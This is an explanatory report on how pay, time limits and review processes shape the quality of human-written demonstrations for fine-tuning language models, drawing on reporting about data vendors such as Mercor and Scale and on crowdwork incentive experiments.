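# How pay, time limits and review affect the quality of written demonstrations for fine-tuning language models

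## How written demonstrations are commissioned, paid for and checked

A demonstration is a person's answer to a prompt, written as an example for a language model to imitate. Developers collect demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, which follows pretraining. In pretraining, a model learns to continue text from a very large body of general writing, much of it from the internet. Without further training, it may well continue a question with more questions instead of an answer. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on a much smaller set of prompts, each paired with a demonstration, until its replies resemble the demonstrations. Paid freelancers write most of these demonstrations, and the model learns to imitate their mistakes as well.

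*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected written demonstrations for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. It gave them detailed written instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The contractors had to work out what whoever wrote each prompt wanted, and skip prompts that were too unclear. The resulting set held about 13,000 prompts, which is tiny compared with the text a model sees in pretraining.

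The imitation works token by token, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each point in an answer the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. For a prompt x and a demonstration made up of the tokens y₁ to y_T, training adjusts the model to make this quantity smaller:

L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)]

The sum is large when the model gave a low probability to the tokens the writer chose. It does not measure truth, effort or whether the writer followed the instructions, so it is calculated the same way for a wrong date as for a right one.

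Suppose a third of the demonstrations for some kind of prompt open by restating the question. The loss is lowest when the model gives that opening a probability of one third, so a well-trained model will restate the question in about a third of its replies to such prompts, though nobody asked for this. If 40 contractors split 13,000 prompts evenly, each would write about 325 demonstrations, or 2.5 per cent of the set. Where writers draw tasks from a common pool, the split won't be even, because faster writers will write more of the set. Developers also train on the same demonstrations more than once. Ouyang and colleagues made sixteen passes through theirs, and although the model's fit to held-out demonstrations got worse after the first pass, people still preferred the answers of models trained for longer.

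### Errors and shortcuts

In one invented prompt, a tenant pastes in a four-page lease and asks whether the landlord may raise the rent before the year is up.

A careful writer reads the lease and answers: "Yes, but only once, and only after the sixth month. Clause 9 requires two months' written notice, and clause 14 limits the increase to 3 per cent."

Another writer also reads the lease but overlooks clause 14 and answers, "Yes, once, after the sixth month, with two months' written notice under clause 9. The lease sets no limit on the amount." This is an error, a defect the writer did not intend. Anyone can find it by comparing the answer with the lease.

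A writer in a hurry answers without opening the lease: "That depends on your lease. Many fixed-term leases hold the rent steady until the term ends, unless they contain a rent-review clause. Check yours for one, and ask your landlord to put any proposed increase in writing." This is a shortcut, a way to finish sooner by skipping work the task called for. The answer reads well and every sentence in it is true, so a reviewer who checks only for false statements will pass it. Pasting in a chatbot's answer is also a shortcut, even if the answer is right.

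The mistaken answer still shows the model the right procedure (read the document, cite the clause), but with one fact wrong. The hurried answer shows it a reply to a question about a document that was written without using the document. A writer can make an honest mistake under any form of pay, but a shortcut saves time, and what the writer gains from that depends on how the vendor pays and what it checks.

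### From the specification to the training set

A task begins when a developer finds that its model does badly at something, such as chemistry. Its staff write a specification that lists the kinds of prompt they want, what a good answer must contain and how many items they need. The developer then pays a vendor, a company that recruits writers and reviewers and sells the resulting data. Vendors compete for eight-figure contracts from about half a dozen AI companies, according to Josh Dzieza's report for The Verge and New York Magazine (2026), which is based on interviews with more than 30 workers and with people inside the trade. The vendor bases its price on how long it expects each task to take. If the developer changes its instructions and the tasks get longer, the vendor either cuts the writers' pay or tries to make them work faster.

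The vendor then recruits the writers. Mercor, a San Francisco company founded in 2023, is the best-documented case. One of its listings, *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, is for people to write research questions, answers and evaluation materials. Applicants talk to an AI interviewer for three minutes and then take a short paid assessment. Those accepted work as independent contractors. They must install time-tracking software, according to a Wall Street Journal article by Katherine Bindley that Mint republished in 2026. A Mercor spokeswoman told Bindley that the software guards against workers using AI to do the job, and that the company had caught some doing so.

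Writers seldom learn whose model they are training. Dzieza found that managers speak only of "the client", and confidentiality agreements forbid workers who find out from telling even their colleagues. The people who wrote answers for InstructGPT, by contrast, could put questions to the people who would train the model on them. One television producer told Dzieza that when he asked for guidance on Slack, he got the words "Use your judgment" and a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes.

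The vendor pays the writer by the hour or by the task. *Hourly pay* is a rate for time worked, which the 2026 listings for experts usually quote. A *piece rate* is a fixed payment for each accepted task, however long it took. A *performance-based bonus* is added to either if the work reaches a stated standard, such as a reviewer's score of four out of five. A *time limit* is the longest time a writer may spend on, or charge for, one task. A *throughput target* is a required number of tasks per hour, day or week.

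Hourly pay can work like a piece rate when the billable time is capped, which the advertised rate doesn't show. A writer who earns $50 an hour but can bill at most three hours per task gets no more than $150 for it, and after the third hour has the same reason to stop as someone paid per task. Vendors impose such caps, and the Turkish news site Bianet (2026) interviewed a contractor whose project shortened the time allowed per task and withheld pay for overruns.

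The finished task then goes to review. A *review stage* is one pass in which another person accepts the demonstration, corrects it or returns it to the writer, and a project may have several. Reviewers are usually contractors of the same vendor, which pays them for their time or for each item, so they also have deadlines. The division of labour varies between projects. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más "escuchado" por Milei* describes a social-work project at Mercor in which one team writes prompts from fictional case files, another reviews the AI's answers rather than a colleague's writing, and a third fills in further information.

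Besides reviewing every task, a vendor may run *spot-checks*, in which someone closely inspects a sample of a writer's work. The consequences for the writer can be severe. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) summarises a Rest of World essay by Julián Posada, a researcher at Yale, who writes that the terms of Outlier, Scale AI's platform, permit the company to delay or suspend pay during an investigation and to close an account at once, for any reason and without notice. Workers for Surge AI told Dzieza that they log in one day to an empty list of tasks. A writer who loses work this way never learns whether any of their answers was bad, or which one.

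Last, the vendor delivers a batch to the developer. The developer may carry out an *audit*, its own inspection of the data before it trains on them, and can refuse what falls short. According to Dzieza, work often stops after a delivery while the developer runs a slower test, training on the batch and examining how the data affected the model. It may then order more, ask for something slightly different or move to another vendor. Only the developer sees how a demonstration affects the model, and it is the party furthest from the person who wrote it.

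### The trade in 2026

Vendors used to recruit mainly for cheap labelling work, but they now also advertise for doctors, lawyers, bankers and poets, and investors have rewarded the change. PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026) reported that Mercor's valuation rose from $10 billion in 2025 to $20 billion in November 2026, when it raised another $750 million. Lora Kelley of The New York Times reported that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day (*The work of helping AI destroy work*, carried by Malaysia's The Star, 2026).

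Most published pay figures come from the vendors' own advertisements. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish summary, takes its ranges from Mercor's pages and from interviews in Fast Company. Bloomberg found the highest rate, $400 an hour for attorneys, in recruiters' advertisements, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) repeated Bloomberg's report.

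| Work | US dollars per hour | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Tagalog-language work in the Philippines | up to 7.50 | Outlier's offers, via Posada (Infobae) |
| Swahili-language work in Tanzania | up to 12.50 | Outlier's offers, via Posada (Infobae) |
| Simple tasks | 12–25 | Mercor's compilation of salary sites (Dagens PS) |
| Tagging Instagram videos | 21, then 16 | a worker's account (Dzieza) |
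| Average AI trainer | 31 | Mercor's compilation of salary sites (Dagens PS) |
| Generalist writing questions and answers | 50–60 | Mercor's listing |
| Poets | up to 150 | Wall Street Journal (Mint) |
| Lawyers | 60–150; up to 400 | Mercor's advertisements (Dagens PS); recruiters' advertisements (PYMNTS) |
| Finance experts | 60–180 | Mercor's advertisements (Dagens PS) |
| Doctors | 110–250; up to 180 | Mercor's advertisements (Dagens PS); Outlier's offers to US doctors (Infobae) |

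Mercor ended a video-tagging project that paid $21 an hour and days later invited the same people, thousands of them, to do the same job at $16. Posada's account in Infobae draws on Dzieza's reporting, so the two count as a single report.

Advertised rates are a poor guide to what people earn. Mercor gives its average as $111 an hour. If that average and the $4 million a day cover the same 30,000 people, each gets about $133 a day, the pay for a little over an hour's work, or eight to nine hours a week. Some do far better. The school social worker in El Cronista's article earns as much from 20 hours a week of AI training as from 40 hours at her main job. Others spend unpaid hours waiting. The contractor Bianet interviewed went from billing 20 hours a week to billing three hours in total over her last two weeks, and spent most of the remaining time refreshing the screen. Courts are also considering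 what counts as paid time. Scale AI and other defendants have agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims over unpaid wages and expenses, while denying that they broke the law. Infobae reported that the judge had not given final approval by 17 November 2026. A suit in Texas accuses Mercor of deducting hours before paying people.

Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, says that developers want three to four times as many experts as the company can supply. Workers describe a shortage of work, with hundreds of people competing for each new batch of tasks. Both could be true. A developer may need organic chemists this month but no linguists. Vendors also don't pay contractors while they wait for work, so they have a strong incentive to sign up more people than they can keep busy.

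Tasks have grown long. A copywriter whom Dzieza calls Katya joined a Mercor project in which each task took several hours, and a retail expert began with a target of eight hours per task, which managers later cut by more than half. Much of that time now goes into writing *rubrics* rather than answers. Rubrics are detailed lists of criteria for judging a response, and developers increasingly want them because they make it possible to score a model's own attempts in fields such as law or advertising, which lack the automatic tests that programmers have. Dzieza does not quantify the shift. In the Conversations with Tyler interview *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, Foody discusses why AI labs need rubrics more than raw text, but he sells rubrics and so is not neutral.

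Workers still write demonstrations, but under other names. Some take a finished rubric and write the "golden output", the ideal answer that satisfies it. Others write a "reasoning trace", which sets out every step towards that answer in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself. Developers now also train on a good deal of model-generated text, but *Training LLMs On My Loved Ones' Data*, a Reboot essay by someone who trains language models for a living, traces that text back to answers that people wrote.

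On Katya's project, the same people wrote the prompt, the ideal response and the rubric. This is efficient, but it weakens the check. If the writer who overlooked clause 14 of the lease had also written the rubric, the 3 per cent cap would be missing from both the answer and the rubric, and a reviewer comparing the two would find nothing wrong.

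## Three views of what makes demonstrations good

A developer that buys a thousand answers to questions about leases may find that many writers missed something, like the one who overlooked clause 14. To reduce these mistakes, the developer could ask the vendor to pay writers more and give them more time, and could answer the writers' questions itself. It could instead pay a second person to check each answer against the lease. Or it could switch to a better vendor and have a model answer the lease questions if the model reads leases as well as the writers do.

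In this report, the three positions are called the conditions view, the review view and the selection view. Few people hold any of them in a pure form, and most projects do some of each, but people still disagree about how to spend additional money.

### The conditions view

People who hold the conditions view think that quality comes from the writing and is expensive to add afterwards. The hurried answer, for example, told the tenant to check the lease. To find out what it left out, a reviewer has to read the lease, which was most of the writer's job. The vendor then pays the reviewer for that reading after already paying a writer who didn't do it. On this view, the vendor would do better to give the writer enough pay and time from the start, and someone to ask when the instructions don't cover a case.

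*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes an OpenAI project in which contractors searched the web through a special browser, collected quotations and wrote answers that cited them. A model learned to imitate both the searching and the writing. The team knew the "conventional wisdom that human labelling tasks should be quick and repeatable" but doubted that it could easily break its own tasks into much simpler ones, though it called simpler tasks a promising direction for research. It paid by the hour, and a demonstration took about 15 minutes on average. In a survey, it asked contractors which tools would help them keep to a high standard and which shortcuts they had come up with. The team combined these good working conditions with a paid trial for new contractors, and it checked the work by hand.

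The argument for contact comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier OpenAI project in which contractors chose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. In previous research, contractors and researchers had meant different things by quality, and the model had learned to write summaries that the contractors liked and the researchers thought fairly poor. To avoid this, Stiennon and colleagues kept a "hands-on relationship" with their contractors. They did the task themselves before writing the instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours, and sometimes discussed disagreements with individual contractors by video call. They paid contractors by the hour rather than by the comparison. On a subset of the comparisons, contractors agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time, while researchers agreed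 with each other 73 per cent.

That agreement is about as high as could be expected, but contact with the contractors doesn't fully explain it. The team also switched to collecting judgments in large batches, kept only contractors who met a minimum standard for speed and agreement, and fired the worst performers. Choosing between two summaries is also much less work than writing one.

Both projects were small. WebGPT had 56 contractors, and five of them supplied about half the data, few enough for a researcher to get to know. That would be harder with the 30,000 people Mercor pays. The workers Josh Dzieza interviewed made much the same case when they complained about time targets and unhelpful managers.

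### The review view

The review view is based on the observation that some work will be bad whatever the buyer does. Bernstein, Little and colleagues (2010) built Soylent, a word processor that sent paragraphs to be shortened or proofread by workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. After dealing with 8,809 workers, they offered the rule of thumb that roughly 30 per cent of the results of open-ended tasks are poor.

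They sorted the problem workers into types. The "Lazy Turker" does as little as possible to get paid. One received an error-filled paragraph from a school essay on *Of Mice and Men* and submitted it after adding a single character to fix one misspelling. The "Eager Beaver" does too much. One was asked to reword a phrase and replaced "dominant" with ten synonyms in a row. Other workers tried to help but introduced new errors, such as calling the novel a film.

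Higher pay might make the lazy worker try harder, but it would not help with the eager one, who already tries too hard. Bernstein and colleagues therefore changed how the work was organised. In their procedure, called Find-Fix-Verify, separate groups of workers find the problems, fix them and vote on the fixes. They reasoned that people are better at judging a suggestion than at producing one. Drawing on their own experience and earlier research, they reported that paying less slows the work down but "does not impact quality". However, these jobs were worth only a few cents each, and writing a careful answer about a four-page lease takes much longer than shortening a sentence.

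*Argonaut* (2015), a co-author's account of a system of that name, describes work closer to writing demonstrations. The company Locu used the system mainly to extract structured data, in tasks that could take more than an hour. One worker did the whole task. A more trusted worker reviewed some of the results and could send them back, so that whoever made a mistake also corrected it and learned from it. Most of the reviewed tasks improved. Reviewers couldn't read everything, so a statistical model predicted which tasks would gain most from a review, which let them catch around 50 per cent more errors for the same amount of reviewing.

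The same account also partly supports the conditions view. Half of the workers stayed for more than two and a half years, and the best of them became reviewers. Once Locu had these long relationships with its workers, knowing who had done a task added little to the prediction, and the task's difficulty mattered far more. The co-author thinks that long relationships change everything, and wishes the research paper had given the idea more attention. Review worked well at Locu, but the people being reviewed were ones the company had kept and promoted.

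A large vendor can't get to know most of its contractors, so it has a practical reason to favour review, which works as well on a stranger's answer as on a colleague's. *How We Engineer World-Class Data at Scale* (Scale, 2026) describes checks on each task, on the whole dataset and on the contributor. AI agents compare every item with the project's rules, and human experts review the borderline cases. Other software estimates whether a chatbot wrote the answer and looks for signs of low effort in how the contributor used the site. Scale says AI labs accept 97 per cent of its data at the first attempt, and it credits this system for that rate. However, the piece ends with a sales pitch, and a customer can accept a batch without finding everything wrong with it. Scale doesn't discuss what it pays contributors or how long it gives them.

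Vendors and developers also use staged checks on labelling. *Scalable multilingual PII annotation for responsible AI in LLMs* (2025) describes a project to mark personal information in text, in which a quality team checked the labels and quality managers then monitored them. Annotators then got extra training on the most common mistakes, as well as live question-and-answer sessions. This is weaker evidence for demonstrations, because marking a name or an address gives annotators less room to take hidden shortcuts than writing an answer does.

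### The selection view

A developer who takes the selection view doesn't need to know why one vendor's answers are worse than another's, whether because the vendor pays badly, its reviewers skim, or something else. The developer only needs to notice the difference before ordering more.

In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) argue for quality over quantity under the heading "Quality Is All You Need". Meta had found that its choice of vendor could markedly affect the finished model. It set aside millions of examples from outside datasets and stopped buying demonstrations at 27,540. It then moved its annotation effort to comparisons, after finding that its model's answers were often competitive with the writers' own. WebGPT offers some support for that last finding. Nakano and colleagues gave their writers time and an hourly wage, and people still preferred the best model's answers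 to the writers' in 56 per cent of comparisons. Unlike the writers, however, that model produced 64 answers to each question and submitted the one that a scoring model rated highest.

By 2025 many teams had gone further and were using synthetic answers, which are written by models. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Ling models, attributes a growing reliance on them to the scarcity of human data and the time and labour that annotation takes. In *Apriel-1.5-15b-Thinker* (2025), "annotator" means a model. The team compared two annotators in small training runs, much as Meta had compared vendors. They saw minimal difference in the results and chose the one that used less computing power. The *EngGPT2* (2026) team used a ready-made synthetic set from NVIDIA, with questions and worked solutions from Qwen and DeepSeek models.

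Developers can measure a dataset's effect directly by training a model with and without it. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports this comparison for a set of synthetic questions and answers. Adding the set raised the model's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, from 30.8 to 41.9, but barely changed its average in mathematics (87.6 to 87.9). This was continued pretraining rather than fine-tuning on demonstrations. The developers also modelled the questions on the training portions of public datasets, including their format, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with the style of the test. The same comparison would work just as well on a batch of demonstrations from a vendor.

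Synthetic answers have their own faults, and developers discard faulty ones too. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) links instructions that mention a date cutoff to models that invent cutoff dates and open replies with "As an AI language model", and reports filtering those instructions out. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026) argues that flawed pairs of problems and solutions can actively harm a model, and proposes stopping a bad answer before the model finishes generating it.

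People still have a role in this approach, but a different one. In *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025), people write answers to the problems that current models find hard, particularly in mathematics and reasoning. For creative writing and open-ended questions, models write and people check. *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2025) reports that prompts from people give better results than prompts from models, even when a model writes every answer. For *UPDESH* (2025), a synthetic dataset in 13 Indic languages, a vendor's native speakers checked the text at a piece rate of $2 per item. They flagged one item in 500 for problematic content, though that count doesn't cover every kind of mistake.

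So under the selection view, the questions of pay and review remain, but they now concern the hardest prompts, where a reviewer is also least likely to spot a mistake. There is also evidence against discarding examples. When Stiennon and colleagues tried to filter their comparisons, the scoring model they trained on them generally got worse. Judgments that the contractors had little confidence in were less useful than the others, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Removing the workers who agreed least with the researchers didn't help either. Bad examples may do less harm in comparisons than in demonstrations, since a right vote can cancel out a wrong one, whereas a model learns to reproduce a bad answer.

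### What each view predicts

A simple formula shows where the views part. Let n be the number of demonstrations and p the share that are defective when the writer submits them. Let d be the detection rate, the share of defective items that review identifies, and let h be the average harm that one remaining defect does to the model. If reviewers correct everything they find and add no mistakes of their own, then

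total harm = n × p × (1 − d) × h

Under the 30 per cent rule for p, 300 of every 1,000 demonstrations are defective, and if reviewers find half of them, 150 remain. If better conditions halve p, 75 remain. If the vendor instead adds another review stage that finds half of what the existing stage missed, 75 also remain. If the developer switches to a vendor whose writers get only 10 per cent wrong and changes nothing else, 50 remain. These figures don't show which view is right, because each of these improvements may be expensive or may not be real.

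Apart from Bernstein and colleagues' remark about pay, the predictions below are inferences from each view, not quotations from the people who hold it.

| Change | Conditions view | Review view | Selection view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise pay | Fewer errors and shortcuts, if writers also have the time to take more care | Faster work, with about the same share of it bad | Worthwhile only if a model trained on the dearer answers does better |
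| Halve the time limit | Many more shortcuts, most of which read well | More defects at first, but a similar final quality if reviewers have time to deal with them | No loss where a model can write the answer; elsewhere, a worse batch for the developer to refuse |
| Add a review stage | Fewer errors but nearly as many shortcuts, and worse work if the money comes out of writers' pay | A clear fall in defects | Little gain with a good vendor; with a bad one, it is cheaper to leave |

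The conditions and review views differ most on the effect of higher pay. Under the conditions view, it should lead to better work, while under the review view, it should lead to the same work sooner. Under both views, a shorter time limit should lead writers to submit worse answers, but the views differ on whether a reviewer would notice.

### The five disputed points

1. The amount of pay. A higher rate may lead the same people to write with more care, attract better writers, or simply fill the project faster. Only the first two lower p.

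2. The form of pay. An hourly wage, a piece rate and a bonus can cost the vendor the same and reward different behaviour. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) treats an annotator's commitment as something that the payment scheme can change, and remarks that developers often ignore such differences between people. If that is right, a vendor could lower p without spending more.

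3. Time pressure. A writer with half the time might waste less of it, or might stop reading the lease. It matters how much slack the old limit contained.

4. The power of checking. Reviewers may have a high detection rate for wrong dates and a low one for missing work. An extra stage also helps much less if its reviewers overlook the same things as the people before them.

5. How much the remaining errors matter. If h is close to zero, a developer can put up with 150 bad answers in 1,000 and spend the money on something else. If the model reproduces a fault about as often as it sees it, 150 bad answers in training could mean that about 15 per cent of its replies to similar prompts are bad too.

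## Whether higher pay produces better work

If a vendor doubles what it pays for each answer about a lease, the answers should be more careful under the conditions view, and much the same but sooner under the review view. Many of the experiments on this question were run on Mechanical Turk, where researchers have paid people from a cent to a few dollars to proofread articles, compare pictures or fill in surveys. Those jobs are much smaller than writing a demonstration, but higher pay improved some kinds of work and not others, and the likely reasons for the difference apply to demonstrations too.

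### More work, but no better

Mason and Watts published the best-known result in 2009, in *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*. In one experiment, they paid people between one and ten cents a task to put shuffled traffic-camera images, taken two seconds apart, back in order. In the other, people looked for words in a jumble of letters. The Penn Gazette, reporting on a lecture by Watts, added that the sorting task had three levels of difficulty and that people did not know about the different pay rates.

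People who were paid more sorted more images, but no more accurately. People solving word puzzles completed more when they were paid for each puzzle than when they were unpaid, but the amount of pay affected neither how many they completed nor how well they did them. The form of pay did affect quality, as people who had to meet a quota before earning anything did better work, for less money, than people on an equivalent piece rate.

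Mason and Watts attributed the result to anchoring, the tendency to judge a number by the first one you see. When they asked people afterwards what the task should pay, people named more than they had been paid, and those who had been paid more named higher amounts. Someone paid ten cents therefore felt no better rewarded than someone paid one cent. Watts told Scientific American's *Online Social Science* that paying more mostly raised what people thought they deserved.

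Yin, Chen and Sun (2013), in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, offer a simpler reason for the lack of improvement. A worker who gets a fixed sum per task earns the most by finishing each one just well enough and starting the next. This explanation assumes that pay didn't depend on quality, but the Gazette mentions a promised bonus for accuracy. If the Gazette is right, the lack of improvement is harder to explain.

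Yin and colleagues then tested anchoring directly. Their workers did two tasks in a row, either clicking on alternating buttons for three minutes or finding five differences between two pictures. Each task paid one cent, plus a bonus of 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents for meeting a set standard. When both tasks carried the same bonus, its size had no effect on quality or time spent. But workers whose bonus fell from 32 cents to 4 found fewer differences the second time, and their drop was 0.62 of a difference larger than that of workers who were offered 4 cents both times. If this holds outside the experiment, the video taggers Mercor invited back at $16 an hour after paying them $21 would work less carefully than people who had never seen the higher rate.

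### A task where money helped

Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, chose proofreading because they wanted a task that people could do better by trying harder. They planted 20 spelling errors in an article of 500 to 700 words. Workers had to enter the line number of each error, the misspelled word and the correct spelling. All 1,000 workers accepted the job after seeing the same preview and the same base payment of 50 cents. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of six groups only after they had accepted, so any difference between the groups came from how people worked and not from who signed up.

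The groups differed in their bonus and in how certain they were of getting the base payment. Some workers got no bonus, some got an extra dollar whatever they did, and some got the dollar only if they found 75 per cent of the typos that other workers found. On Mechanical Turk, a customer can reject work, which leaves the worker unpaid and lowers their approval rating. Half of the workers faced this usual risk. The researchers promised the other half the base payment for finding a single typo, and put the first typo within the opening lines.

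| Bonus | Ordinary uncertainty | Acceptance guaranteed for one typo |
|---|---|---|
| None | baseline | 1.5 fewer typos found |
| $1 for everyone | 1.3 more | about the same as the baseline |
| $1 for finding 75 per cent | 1.3 more | no significant change from the group without the guarantee |

The effects are modest, since an extra 1.3 typos is 6.5 per cent of the 20 in the article. The significant results also passed the usual statistical threshold by fairly small margins, using one-sided tests corrected for six comparisons. But the direction is clear enough that simply paying more improved the work, contrary to Mason and Watts. Telling people that finding one typo was enough lowered quality by slightly more than the dollar raised it.

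The two bonuses had the same effect, but the conditional one cost less. Paying everyone the dollar brought the cost to $1.50 a worker, while the conditional bonus brought it to 97 cents because only about 47 per cent of workers earned it. Each additional typo found therefore cost about 77 cents with the unconditional bonus and 36 cents with the conditional one.

In follow-up experiments, Ho and colleagues varied the size of the bonus and the standard for earning it. A 5-cent bonus had no effect. With larger bonuses, workers found an average of 1.4 more typos for each extra dollar, but the returns diminished. Bonus size may explain why some earlier studies found little effect. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, by Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011), compared fourteen schemes and found little difference between most of them, but its bonuses were only 3 cents on a base of 30. In the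 study by Yin and colleagues, even the smallest bonus was four times the base payment, and there was no group without a bonus for comparison.

The standard workers had to meet mattered less, within limits. Workers who had to find 25 per cent of the typos others found caught 1.1 more than the control group, though this difference was not statistically significant. Those who had to find 75 per cent caught 1.2 more. A standard of 100 per cent brought no clear gain, perhaps because some people gave up.

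The article had 20 typos, so a standard of 25 per cent of what others found required at most five. Yet workers given that standard found 1.9 more typos than workers who only had to find five. The 25 per cent group didn't know how many typos there were, and may have aimed high to be safe. This is weak evidence for keeping writers guessing about the standard for a bonus, because everyone in the experiment knew what a typo was, while a writer who doesn't know what a good answer contains can't aim for one, however large the bonus.

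### Effort-responsive tasks

Ho and colleagues repeated the bonus experiment with other tasks. In one, they invited 800 workers to decide whether the two images in each of 20 pairs were identical. Workers gave more correct answers for a flat $1.50 than for a flat 50 cents, and the most for 50 cents plus a conditional $1 bonus. In tasks using handwriting and recorded speech, the bonus made almost no difference.

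| Task | Each extra minute went with | Effect of a conditional $1 bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Proofreading an article | 0.42 more typos found | 1.2 to 1.3 more typos |
| Comparing pairs of images | 0.17 more correct answers | better than any flat payment |
| Transcribing handwriting | no significant change | none overall; workers were already 95.2 per cent accurate |
| Transcribing heavily accented speech | no significant change | none; accuracy without the bonus was 75.4 per cent |

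Researchers call the first two tasks effort-responsive, meaning that more effort produces measurably better work. The transcription tasks were not effort-responsive, for different reasons. Most of the handwriting was so easy to read that there was little room for improvement. The speech left plenty of room, but offering workers a dollar didn't help them make out words they couldn't understand.

A customer can therefore test cheaply whether a bonus is likely to help. Before offering one, they can give the task to a small group at fixed pay, record how long each person takes, and plot time against quality. If quality rises with time, a bonus may be worth trying; otherwise, it will probably waste money. The test uses time as a stand-in for effort, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the link across their four tasks is a correlation. People who care more about their work may both take longer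 and do it better.

### What the worker believes about acceptance

To explain their results, Ho and colleagues wrote down what a worker stands to gain from producing work of quality q:

gain(q) = p × P(accepted | q) + b × P(bonus | q) − c(q)

Here p is the base payment, b is the bonus and c(q) is the effort the worker needs to produce work of quality q. The two probabilities are the worker's own beliefs, which may be wrong. The worker chooses the quality with the largest gain.

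Suppose a writer gets $50 for an answer about the lease if the answer is accepted, and reading the lease properly feels like $15 worth of extra effort. The writer thinks a careful answer has a 95 per cent chance of acceptance and a hurried one 75 per cent. Care raises the expected payment by 20 per cent of $50, or $10, which is less than $15, so the writer hurries. If the vendor pays $100, care raises the expected payment by $20, so the writer reads the lease properly.

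Now suppose the writer has learned that reviewers pass anything that reads well, so that either answer has a 95 per cent chance of passing. Care then adds nothing to the expected payment, whether the rate is $50 or $500. In this model higher pay improves the work only if the worker expects bad work to fail, so a vendor that raises pay without checking whether writers read the leases gets little for its money. Neither the conditions view nor the review view predicts this, because both treat pay and review as alternatives.

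A bonus can make careful work worthwhile for less money than doubling the pay. Suppose the base stays at $50, the writer's original beliefs about acceptance are unchanged, and the writer expects to win a $25 bonus 60 per cent of the time with a careful answer and 10 per cent with a hurried one. Care then adds $22.50 to the writer's expected pay, $10 from the better chance of acceptance and $12.50 from the bonus, which is enough to justify the extra work. A careful answer costs the vendor $62.50 on average, compared with $95 if it doubles the pay. This only works if whoever awards the bonus can tell careful answers from hurried ones.

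The model may also explain why Mason and Watts found no improvement. They gave their workers additional instructions, which may have already made clear how much effort was enough. Other studies that found no effect used easy tasks that people did well even for low pay. In either case, a higher rate gives workers no new reason to take care. This explanation is plausible, but Ho and colleagues didn't test it by repeating the image-sorting task with vaguer instructions.

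One of Ho and colleagues' own results also doesn't fit the model well. Under the model, an unconditional raise should change nothing if acceptance is certain. Yet among workers with the guarantee, those who got the extra dollar found about 1.5 more typos than those who didn't. That figure is the difference between the published averages, and it isn't one of the six comparisons that Ho and colleagues tested. Some workers may have doubted the guarantee. Or people who think they are getting decent pay may work harder whether or not anyone checks, which would support the conditions view.

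Ho and colleagues argue against gratitude as an explanation. In the picture task, workers who got a surprise dollar after accepting the job did no better than workers who knew about the full $1.50 from the start. This makes it unlikely that the surprise itself improved the work, but both groups may still have felt well treated. They also cite an experiment by Gilchrist, Luca and Malhotra on the freelance site oDesk (now Upwork), in which people who accepted a job at $3 an hour and then heard they would get $4 outperformed people hired at $4. The oDesk jobs took three hours, whereas the picture task took about nine minutes. A demonstration that takes an afternoon is closer in length to the oDesk job, so goodwill may matter more for it.

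### Other experiments on the amount of pay

*The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research* (2021) reports that most researchers found no link between pay and quality. It quotes Litman, Robinson and Rosenzweig, who concluded that "payment rates have virtually no detectable influence on data quality". A smaller group disagreed, including Aker and colleagues (2012), who found that higher pay generally produced better results.

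Some of the studies that found no effect of pay are weak evidence about demonstrations, because participants had no way to do well or badly. Andersen and Lau (2018), in *Pay Rates and Subject Performance in Social Science Experiments*, paid 364 people $2, $4, $6 or $8 to follow a simulated election campaign for up to an hour and vote. They found no consistent effect on attention, time spent or how much people read. But there was no correct vote, and nearly everyone passed the attention checks. On two of those checks, the $2 group had pass rates of 88 and 86 per cent, compared with 100 per cent in every other group, but the difference wasn't statistically significant and didn't recur later in the study.

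*Does the size of rewards influence performance in cognitively demanding tasks?* (Holst-Hansen, Bergenholtz and Schwieren, 2020) reports a Danish laboratory experiment in which 149 people worked on addition puzzles and anagrams, with ten minutes for each set. Some were paid 2 kroner for each correct solution and others 10. The fivefold difference had no significant effect on performance, reported effort or enjoyment. This result is harder to dismiss because people solved fewer than a quarter of the puzzles on average, so they had room to improve, and because their pay depended directly on getting the answers right.

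This is consistent with Ho and colleagues, who also saw little gain from raising an already adequate bonus. People on the lower rate had only ten minutes and may already have been working as fast as they could. The experiment gives reason to doubt that a lawyer paid $300 an hour would write better answers than the same lawyer paid $150, if the checks are the same.

Earlier laboratory experiments had mixed results. Holst-Hansen and colleagues describe two teams that used the same IQ-like test. In Israel, a very small payment per answer produced worse results than no payment, and larger payments produced better results. In Germany, the very small payment produced the best results. Ariely and colleagues found that very large rewards made people perform worse, possibly because they lost their concentration or their nerve.

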